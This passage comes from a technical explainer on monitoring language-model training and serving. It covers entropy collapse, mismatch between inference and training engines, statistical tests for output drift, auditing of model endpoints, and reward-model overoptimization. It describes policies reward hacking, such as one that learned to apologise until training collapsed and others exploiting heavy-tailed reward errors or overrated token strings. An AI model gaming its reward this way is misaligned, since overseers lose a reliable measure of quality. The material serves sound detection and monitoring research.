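where $R$ is the test score and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. Since $e^{\mathcal H}$ is roughly the policy's perplexity on its own text, the score rises in a straight line as that perplexity falls. The score can't exceed $b-a$, its value at zero entropy.

A monitor can compare a model's measured score with the score the formula predicts from its entropy. Suppose a model scores 30% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 40% at 0.3. Then $a\approx21.2$ and $b\approx68.6$, so the score should reach 42.7% at an entropy of 0.2 and can never exceed 47.4%. If entropy falls to 0.2 and the score is still 40%, the model has become more repetitive without becoming more accurate. However, the fit applies to tasks with checkable answers. In the PPO run of Zheng and colleagues, a learned model supplied the reward, and entropy fell without a matching gain in quality.

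Losing entropy matters because a policy that always tries the same thing has nothing better to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes early accuracy gains that use up entropy, followed by a stage in which the lack of entropy blocks further gains. Cui's team tested this by keeping entropy up during training. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for their method in an open-source training library, this beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The entropy collapse therefore seems to cause at least part of the plateau.

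*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that the worse the collapse, the worse the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It attributes the collapse mainly to training that raises the probability of tokens in better-than-average answers, and finds that the diversity of the training data affects how entropy changes.

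Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on model architecture, training dynamics and PPO's limits on updates. It adds its own explanation, that random errors accumulate over a long training run. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward is enough by itself.

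For example, a policy might give two equally good answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a bad answer 0.4. If the good answers earn a reward of 1 and the bad one 0, the average reward is 0.6. The basic gradient changes each answer's logit (the raw number behind its probability) in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That gives $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ for the first good answer and $0.2\times0.4=0.08$ for the second. The first answer's logit rises twice as much, so its lead over the second grows even though they are equally good.

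Rising entropy can also be a problem. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise swamps the training signal. The table of contents of *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, lists both failures in one search assistant. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. An entropy alarm therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

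### Entropy and diversity can disagree

Average entropy does not reliably measure how different a policy's answers are. Suppose a policy writes 100-token answers in which the first token selects one of four methods at random and determines the rest. The average entropy is only 0.014 nats, even though the methods differ. Another policy always uses the same method but chooses at random between two synonyms at 20 positions. Its average entropy is 0.139 nats, ten times higher, although all its answers mean the same thing. To measure diversity, engineers have to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them.

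*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The study covered 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity. The same training method led to different losses of diversity depending on the data used earlier, so a diversity score from another model makes a poor baseline. The study also found that the loss was in the model's weights, not in the format of its written reasoning. Asking the model to answer in a different format is therefore unlikely to restore diversity.

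### When two engines score the same answer

Perplexity can also be used to check the software during training. Large systems usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The training engine therefore trains on text that its own version of the policy would have produced at slightly different frequencies.

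Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured the disagreement by scoring each answer twice. With $\pi$ for the training engine and $\mu$ for the inference engine, their indicator over a batch of $N$ answers is

$$\Delta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_t \log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t}) - \sum_t\log\mu(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\Big| .$$

They call this a difference in log-perplexity, although they sum over the tokens of an answer instead of averaging. Longer answers can therefore raise $\Delta$ even if the disagreement per token stays the same.

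The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with an automatic checker. Accuracy on the validation problems collapsed near step 300, and $\Delta$ rose at about the same time, so it is useful for diagnosis but gives little advance warning. Answer length gave a much earlier warning, as the average had jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The paper proves that the error in the training gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

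Zhang and colleagues used the jump in length to decide when to start cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They started at about 1.8 times the step at which length had surged. On the 4-billion-parameter model, whose surge came near step 110, cutting the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while cutting it every 250 steps only delayed it. On an 8-billion-parameter model with a surge near step 90, an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 is based on only two models from one family. A surge in length can also accompany better reasoning, so it is a good reason to look more closely at a run but only weak evidence that the run is failing.

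A rise in $\Delta$ during a collapse doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this by running the same training with two inference engines, a standard one and a slower one whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter model, validation reward with the standard engine fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching engine it rose to 0.534, which shows that the numerical mismatch alone was enough to ruin the run.

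All these runs used automatic checkers, but the mismatch arises before an answer is scored. It should therefore affect RLHF as well, though perhaps less severely where answers run to hundreds of tokens instead of thousands. It can also matter after release, because an upgrade to the serving software may change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. Scoring stored answers with the old and new versions of the software would reveal such a change.

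### One token can be enough

Averaging over tokens can almost completely hide a disagreement between the inference and training engines. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Next*, found that a few tokens, or even one, often triggered the collapse of an answer. The inference engine gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training engine gave it about 0.01. For the other tokens, the difference averaged around 0.001. In a 1,000-token answer, one triggering token raises the mean difference from 0.0010 to only about 0.0014, but the maximum to 0.39.

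The odd token affects every token after it. The team saw a feedback loop when it trained its model to understand images. Garbled tokens entered the training data, training made some of them more likely, and entropy rose sharply. To stop this, the team discarded any answer in which a single token's probabilities differed by more than a set threshold, and any answer whose entropy was far above the batch average. It also charted how many answers per batch contained at least one gap above 0.4, which is a better warning sign than the mean.

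*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives an example of such a token. After an 8-billion-parameter model had written "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a new paragraph. In another run, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, but the usual KL estimates between successive versions of the policy stayed nearly flat. They did so partly because positive and negative values of $k_1$ cancel when summed. $\Delta$ has a similar weakness, because it takes the absolute value only after summing over the answer.

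Even a per-token threshold misses some cases. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the disagreement, measured in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is about equally large for confident and unconfident tokens. By that measure, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 are about as far apart as 0.990 and 0.993. A fixed limit on the probability difference would flag the first pair but miss the second.

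The extreme values were much more common in mixture-of-experts models than in an ordinary dense model, where the disagreements stayed close to zero. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny rounding difference can make the two engines send a token through different parts, and the effect grows through the remaining layers. An operator who moves from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model will therefore need a new baseline for this signal, even if the training data and reward stay the same.

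## How can two samples of answers be tested for a difference?

Two samples of answers nearly always differ, because the policy chooses its tokens at random. If the average answer had 240 tokens last month and has 252 today, the policy may have drifted, or the new sample may just contain a few long answers. A two-sample test estimates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The operator picks a limit in advance, usually 5% or 1%, and treats a lower p-value as a sign of change. With a limit of 5%, an unchanged policy still causes a false alarm in about one test out of 20, so daily testing needs a correction. A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change.

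As with KL, the policy should answer the same prompts both times.

### A permutation test by hand

Suppose four baseline answers to a prompt have 110, 120, 130 and 150 words, and four answers from today have 140, 160, 170 and 190. The means are 127.5 and 165 words, a difference of 37.5.

If nothing has changed, the labels "baseline" and "today" are arbitrary, so all 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two labelled groups of four were equally likely. The test computes the difference in means for each division and counts how many differences are at least 37.5.

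| One group | Other group | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 120, 130, 150 | 140, 160, 170, 190 | 37.5 (observed) |
| 110, 120, 130, 140 | 150, 160, 170, 190 | 42.5 |

Each row counts twice because the two labels can be swapped. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, just above the 5% limit. If every answer from today had been longer than every baseline answer, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029. With only three answers in each group, there are 20 divisions and the p-value can't go below 0.10, so a test at the 5% level could never raise an alarm.

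With 250 answers on each side, there are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so a program shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The same procedure works for any measure of difference. When there are several prompts, it is safest to shuffle only among answers to the same prompt, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does, because answers about coding and answers about medicine aren't interchangeable.

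### Testing one feature with Kolmogorov-Smirnov

A comparison of means misses some changes. If half the answers become 100 words longer and the other half 100 words shorter, the mean stays where it was. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test compares whole distributions of a single feature. Let $F_{\text{base}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{now}}(t)$ be the shares of answers in each sample with a value of at most $t$. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

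$$D = \max_t \big|F_{\text{base}}(t) - F_{\text{now}}(t)\big| .$$

In the example, three of the four baseline answers have at most 130 words and none of today's do, so $D = 0.75$. The exact p-value is 0.23, which is much weaker evidence than the difference in means gave for the same eight numbers. For large samples of $n$ answers each, $D$ must exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ to be significant at the 5% level.

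Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, applied this test to 22,000 short fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. The features included word count, sentiment, variety of vocabulary, and perplexity under GPT-2. On perplexity, the test separated all four pairs of models compared and found no difference between two halves of any one model's texts.

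The team then mixed texts from two models and changed the proportions slightly. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count revealed a shift of 3 percentage points in 97% of comparisons. With 22,000 texts, it revealed a shift of 2 points in 84%. No feature revealed a shift of 1 point, because replacing 1% of the texts can't change $D$ by more than 0.01, and the threshold for 22,000 texts is 0.013.

These power figures may not hold for fresh samples. One of the 1-point comparisons gave a p-value of 1.000, which independent samples of this size would almost never produce. The compared samples therefore probably shared most of their texts. With fresh texts each time, power would rise more gradually with the size of the shift.

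An operator rarely knows beforehand which feature will change, so may test many. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by lowering the p-value each feature must reach, from 5% to 0.5% if there are ten. In *You've Changed*, testing the features together with this correction always detected a 4-point shift with 11,000 texts, which is nearly as good as testing word count alone.

Dima and colleagues also appended a line to the system prompt of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). The line told the model to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest model ever. The resulting reviews looked ordinary individually, but across 3,000 reviews the average sentiment score fell from 0.584 to 0.420, with a p-value of about $5\times10^{-26}$. A line about being the brightest and happiest model also lowered the score, to 0.480.

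Counting words costs almost nothing, but generating the texts is more expensive. A sample of 22,000 texts contained between 1.8 and 6.2 million tokens, depending on the model. At $12 per million output tokens, each sample would cost roughly $21 to $75.

### Comparing whole answers with MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs far fewer answers, because it uses their wording as well as their length. It requires a kernel, which is a function $k$ that measures how similar two answers are. The estimate is the average similarity within each sample minus twice the average similarity between the samples:

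$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar k_{\text{base,base}} + \bar k_{\text{now,now}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{base,now}} .$$

Suppose the baseline answers are "Yes it is" and "Yes it does", and today's are "Sure it is" and "Sure it does". Let $k$ count the positions at which two answers have the same word. The two baseline answers match in two positions, and so do today's two. Across the samples, the four possible pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The estimate is the sum of the two within-sample values minus twice this average, or $2+2-2(1.5)=1$. A permutation test then checks whether 1 is larger than the estimates usually obtained after shuffling the sample labels.

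*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this position-by-position kernel, called the Hamming kernel, to check whether companies that serve open models use the published weights. Each model continued 25 Wikipedia passages, drawn from five languages, ten times each for up to 50 tokens. With these 250 answers per side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text.

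Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test always detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 70B, but for Gemma-2 9B it raised an alarm only 6% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting 42 steps of fine-tuning, even when the training data were code and the test passages came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) in the summer of 2024. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched those from Meta's weights at either full or half precision. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1.

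The Hamming kernel misses changes in how words are combined if each word stays as frequent at each position. For example, a policy might answer "safe, take it" half the time and "unsafe, avoid it" the other half. If it switches to "safe, avoid it" and "unsafe, take it" in equal shares, the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts all shared substrings would detect any difference given enough samples, but it is slow to compute.

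A test can also compare the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* computes the energy distance, which is closely related to MMD, between the two samples' embeddings for each prompt. It then sums the distances over all prompts and gets the p-value from a permutation test.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

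A classifier can find features that distinguish the two samples without the operator specifying them. The operator labels every answer "baseline" or "today", trains a classifier on half of them and has it predict the labels of the rest. If the samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips. With 200 held-out answers, half from each sample, at least 113 (56.5%) must be labeled correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

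The answers that the classifier labels most confidently are also a good place to look for what has changed. But half the answers go into training, so the method suits an operator with thousands of answers better than an auditor with 250. The classifier also uses irrelevant differences between the samples. If the logging software began to strip blank lines last week, the classifier will detect that before anything else.

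Most of the relevant research is about identifying models rather than detecting drift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions work that fine-tuned embedding models to recognize which of five language models had written a text. Two versions of one policy are usually much more alike than those five models are.

### Testing token probabilities

Every test so far has to overcome the randomness of sampling. Chauvin and colleagues avoid most of it by comparing log-probabilities. Their method goes as follows:

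1. Send the single letter "x" to the model ten times in each period, and request one token of output with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one of these lists, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log-probability over the ten requests in each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
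5. Shuffle the requests between the two periods to get a p-value.

They compared this with two other methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The alterations included fine-tuning, added noise and the removal of some weights. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Cost per year |
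|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the main reason to prefer log-probabilities over algebra questions is their lower cost. The yearly cost figures assume GPT-4.1 prices and one request per prompt every hour. At that rate, collecting one of the two samples for a test takes ten hours.

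The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, was harder to detect because one LoRA step moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to verify. Of the companies they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

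An operator who runs the policy does not have this problem and can score stored baseline answers again at any time. To check only whether the weights have changed, it is simpler to compare checksums of the weight files. The statistical test can also detect changes in the serving software.

### Choosing prompts that react to small changes

Most prompts are insensitive to a slight change in the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) worked out which prompts are sensitive. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied for first place, and an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability relative to the other goes from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%. If one token had instead started with a logit lead of 2, the model would give the same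 answer at that low temperature before and after the update.

Near-ties are easy to find. The method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples these prompts 50 times for the baseline and three times at every later check. In tests on altered models, five such prompts gave an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. On 53 commercial endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes in 23 days, and one provider's public changelog confirmed one of them.

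Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because language models have strong and distinctive preferences in such choices. They store 1,000 answers to each of five prompts, then collect 50 new answers to each. A chi-squared test measures how far the counts are from what would be expected if the old and new answers had the same proportions. On the four models studied in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. But the experiments replaced one model with a different one, and drift within a single model is likely to be much harder to detect.

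### Alarms when the model hasn't changed

A model with fixed weights doesn't always return the same probabilities. Rounding depends on which other requests the server processes in the same batch, and successive requests may reach different GPUs. A permutation test still works if both samples contain the same mixture of this noise. If the baseline comes from a quiet Sunday night and the new sample from a busy Monday morning, the test may detect the difference in load. Spreading both samples over the same hours of the week helps prevent this.

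Chauvin and colleagues set a much stricter limit than 5% when they tracked log-probabilities live. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 requests and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This limit suppresses noise, but the baseline moves with the data, so a slow drift could go unreported.

Sampling settings are a bigger problem. Model Equality Testing rejected nearly every sample when the temperature was 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, although the weights were identical. Miao and colleagues tried 26 changes of settings on unchanged models. Their test accepted DeepSeek's Flash model as unchanged at most 1% of the time when they changed the instructions, for example by asking for answers in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the tests under minor changes, such as a neutral system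 prompt.

An operator can log the settings and keep them fixed for the test. An outside auditor has to allow for settings a provider might legitimately use, which can make a test useless. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated Model Equality Testing on a pool of such settings. With 200 requests, the test then had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with a different model.

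The paper's own method scores each answer under the advertised model. If $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token that appeared, $H_t$ the entropy at that position and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the negative log-probability there, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}} .$$

For answers that the model itself wrote at the assumed temperature, $z$ averages zero. The method finds the temperature that brings the whole batch closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests, its power to detect a 10% substitution by the main substitute model ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, depending on the model and the settings. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary endpoints.

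This method is well suited to detecting a provider that secretly mixes in another model, but poorly suited to detecting drift caused by RLHF. A policy whose entropy has fallen produces text as if it were sampled at a lower temperature, and the method corrects for temperature differences before it counts anything.

### Changes that the test misses

The choice of prompts can determine whether a test detects a change. For one Llama model, Gao and colleagues' test had an 11% chance of detecting 8-bit quantization with English Wikipedia passages and a 100% chance with French ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used their test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that passing doesn't guarantee that a reseller serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the samples it evaluates. Tests of the first token can also miss a provider that shortens answers by raising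 the probability of the end-of-text token, because the first token may not change.

Rare behaviour is hard to detect even with suitable prompts. In the earlier example, invented legal citations rise from 0.1% of answers to 1%, so the expected number in 250 answers rises from 0.25 to 2.5. Even a test that counted invented citations directly would need at least six in the new sample and none in the baseline to be significant at 5%, and the chance of that is under 5%. A general test such as MMD would probably do no better. Detecting the rise would require thousands of answers, or prompts that ask for legal citations.

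Embeddings can hide a change too. Changing "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg" is a dangerous error, yet the two sentences may have almost the same embedding. In *You've Changed*, the embedding feature never revealed a 5-point shift between the two models at either sample size, while word count always did. The team had compressed each embedding to a single number for the K-S test, so this wasn't a fair trial of embeddings in general, but it does show that a sophisticated feature can work less well than word count.

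### Differences too small to matter

With enough answers, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, then made a trivial change to the wording. The share of "yes" answers went from 87.0% to 94.8%. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically zero, although no user would consider the two questions different.

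One proposal is to measure the "yes" rate for several harmless rewordings first, then raise an alarm only if the new rate differs from every one of those rates by more than a set margin. Each additional rewording makes it more likely that one of the estimates is close to the new rate by accident, so using too many makes the test more likely to miss a real change.

A significant difference may not affect quality. Gao and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.39 between MMD and accuracy on a set of programming problems. Some endpoints that differed from the published weights were more accurate, and others were less accurate. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably only a change in how the tokens were displayed, since the probabilities stayed the same.

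It is better to decide in advance how large a change would matter, and to report the difference with its margin of error. Suppose a policy refused 50.0% of a set of borderline requests last month and refuses 50.5% today, with 100,000 answers in each sample. The p-value is about 0.025, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.06 to 0.94 percentage points, so an operator who had decided to tolerate changes of up to 2 points could leave the policy alone.

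## What does a shift in reward-model scores mean?

Suppose a policy's average reward-model score on a fixed set of prompts rises from 1.0 to 1.2 between two checkpoints. The prompts and the reward model are the same, so the policy's answers must have changed. The answers may be better, or the policy may have found something that the reward model overrates. An operator needs evidence from outside the reward model to tell which, but well-kept score records narrow the possible explanations.

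### What to record

The mean score would rise by 0.2 if every answer gained 0.2, if a tenth of the answers gained 2, or if one answer in a thousand gained 200. A uniform gain moves the median by 0.2 and doesn't change the standard deviation. In the other two cases, the median barely moves and the standard deviation grows. The top percentiles then show how few answers caused the rise. Storing every score with its prompt and answer makes it possible to compute all of these statistics later.

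It also helps to score several answers to each prompt and record the gaps between their scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on training its open chat models, plots the gap between the best and median scores among up to 100 answers to a prompt. Meta interpreted this gap as the possible gain from keeping only the best answer. A shrinking gap means that the policy's answers have become more alike or that the reward model no longer distinguishes between them.

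Liu and colleagues also recommend tracking disagreement between scorers, along with any answers that have an unusually high reward but weak independent validation, which are the ones to read by hand.

The records should hold raw scores. Meta's team whitened its scores before training, which normally means rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitening each batch separately makes every batch's mean 0, however far the policy has drifted.

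### Scores have no common zero

The Bradley-Terry formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A model that scores every answer about tax two points lower than every poem may still rank the answers to each prompt perfectly. This is another reason to keep the prompts fixed when comparing scores.

Two reward models may also differ in scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put each model's score $s_j$ on a common scale with

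$$r_j = \frac{s_j-\mu_j}{\tau_j}.$$

In the simplest version, $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $j$'s scores on a calibration sample that isn't used for training or evaluation. Suppose one model's scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 5 with a standard deviation of 4. A score of 2 from the first model is 2 standard deviations above its average, while a score of 7 from the second is only 0.5 standard deviations above.

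Rescaling a reward-model score doesn't turn it into the probability that the answer is good. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) passed the raw scores of a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model through the logistic function. The result was 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47.

### How the mean can rise while quality falls

Random error in the reward model exaggerates improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5 respectively. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be $3\times\frac{1}{1+0.5}=2$ points better than average, so a third of its apparent gain is noise.

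Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors change as the answers change, for example when the model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where length helps.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned this and kept apologising until training collapsed. In Verma's search assistant, the training score stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't help, so Verma blamed the design of the reward.

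### The overoptimization curve

Asking people to judge quality throughout many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The gold model also scored the policy's answers, but they did not use those scores to train the policy.

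The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain over the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. $R$ peaks where its derivative, $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, is zero, which is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is at $d = e^{2.33}\approx10.3$.

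| $d$ | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.01 |

Stopping early loses little of the possible gain in this example, since the policy has 84% of it at less than a quarter of the KL at the peak. But the location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. If $\beta$ were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would be at 403 nats. A KL limit taken from another run is therefore unreliable, and fitting the constants to one's own run requires gold scores, which ordinary RLHF doesn't provide.

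How the gold score changes with KL also depends on the optimization method. Gao's team also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, with different constants. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of only 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve and to overoptimize.

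Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Two runs with the same proxy score could therefore differ in true quality, although the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

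The formula also gives an estimate of how much retraining the reward model helps. If a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain increases by $\beta d\log k$. In the example, going from one round to two adds 2.1 points, and going from two to four adds another 2.1. Wang and colleagues also note that the benefit of retraining shrinks with each round. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao's team expected it to fail for very short rounds.

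The gold model is the main weakness of this evidence. It was a reward model of the same general kind as the proxies, so the experiment couldn't capture errors that all of them shared or any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Direct alignment and the amount of preference data

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs. The policy still has an implicit reward, equal to a constant times the log-ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give a response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

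The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one method, IPO. Gao's formula fitted the win rate with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. So removing the reward model doesn't remove overoptimization, and it takes away a useful signal. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no discernible relationship with the win rate, so that accuracy could improve during DPO training while the model's summaries got worse.

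In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from optimization satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more KL can't raise the limit on the gain. With $p=1$, the most favorable value, the logarithm is about 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

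Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Without label noise, the best gold score grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than those methods do, so 13 nats isn't a sensible limit for a PPO run. But the limit in their result depends on the data used to train the particular reward model, so an operator who replaces the reward model should set the alarm thresholds again.

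### A few enormous scores

Suppose the reference model produces a garbled answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 points above average. If the policy learns to produce it once in 1,000 attempts, the mean score rises by about 1. The KL divergence rises by only 0.004 nats, and nearly all users get the same answers as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward at almost zero KL divergence from the original model while being no better than it. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty does improve quality. Kwa and colleagues doubted that real errors are independent of quality.

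They used a Q-Q plot and the Hill estimator to look for heavy tails. A Q-Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal distribution, and an upward bend at the upper end indicates a heavier tail. The Hill estimator divides each of the top $k$ scores by the $(k+1)$th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle at a steady value as $k$ varies. Because the estimator uses ratios, its value depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale, so a monitor should centre the scores the same way every time.

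Kwa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 16,000 generated answers looked approximately normal. They also searched for token strings that the model overrated. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the mean score by less than 0.03, a small benefit for that much divergence.

However, a tail that is light at the start may become heavier. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), an attack that searched for overrated token strings enlarged the upper tail even under a KL penalty. The target reward kept rising while a gold reward rose and then fell. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that can penalize large probability ratios more heavily, reduced both effects. The long tail in the PPO run of *Secrets of RLHF* fits this pattern.

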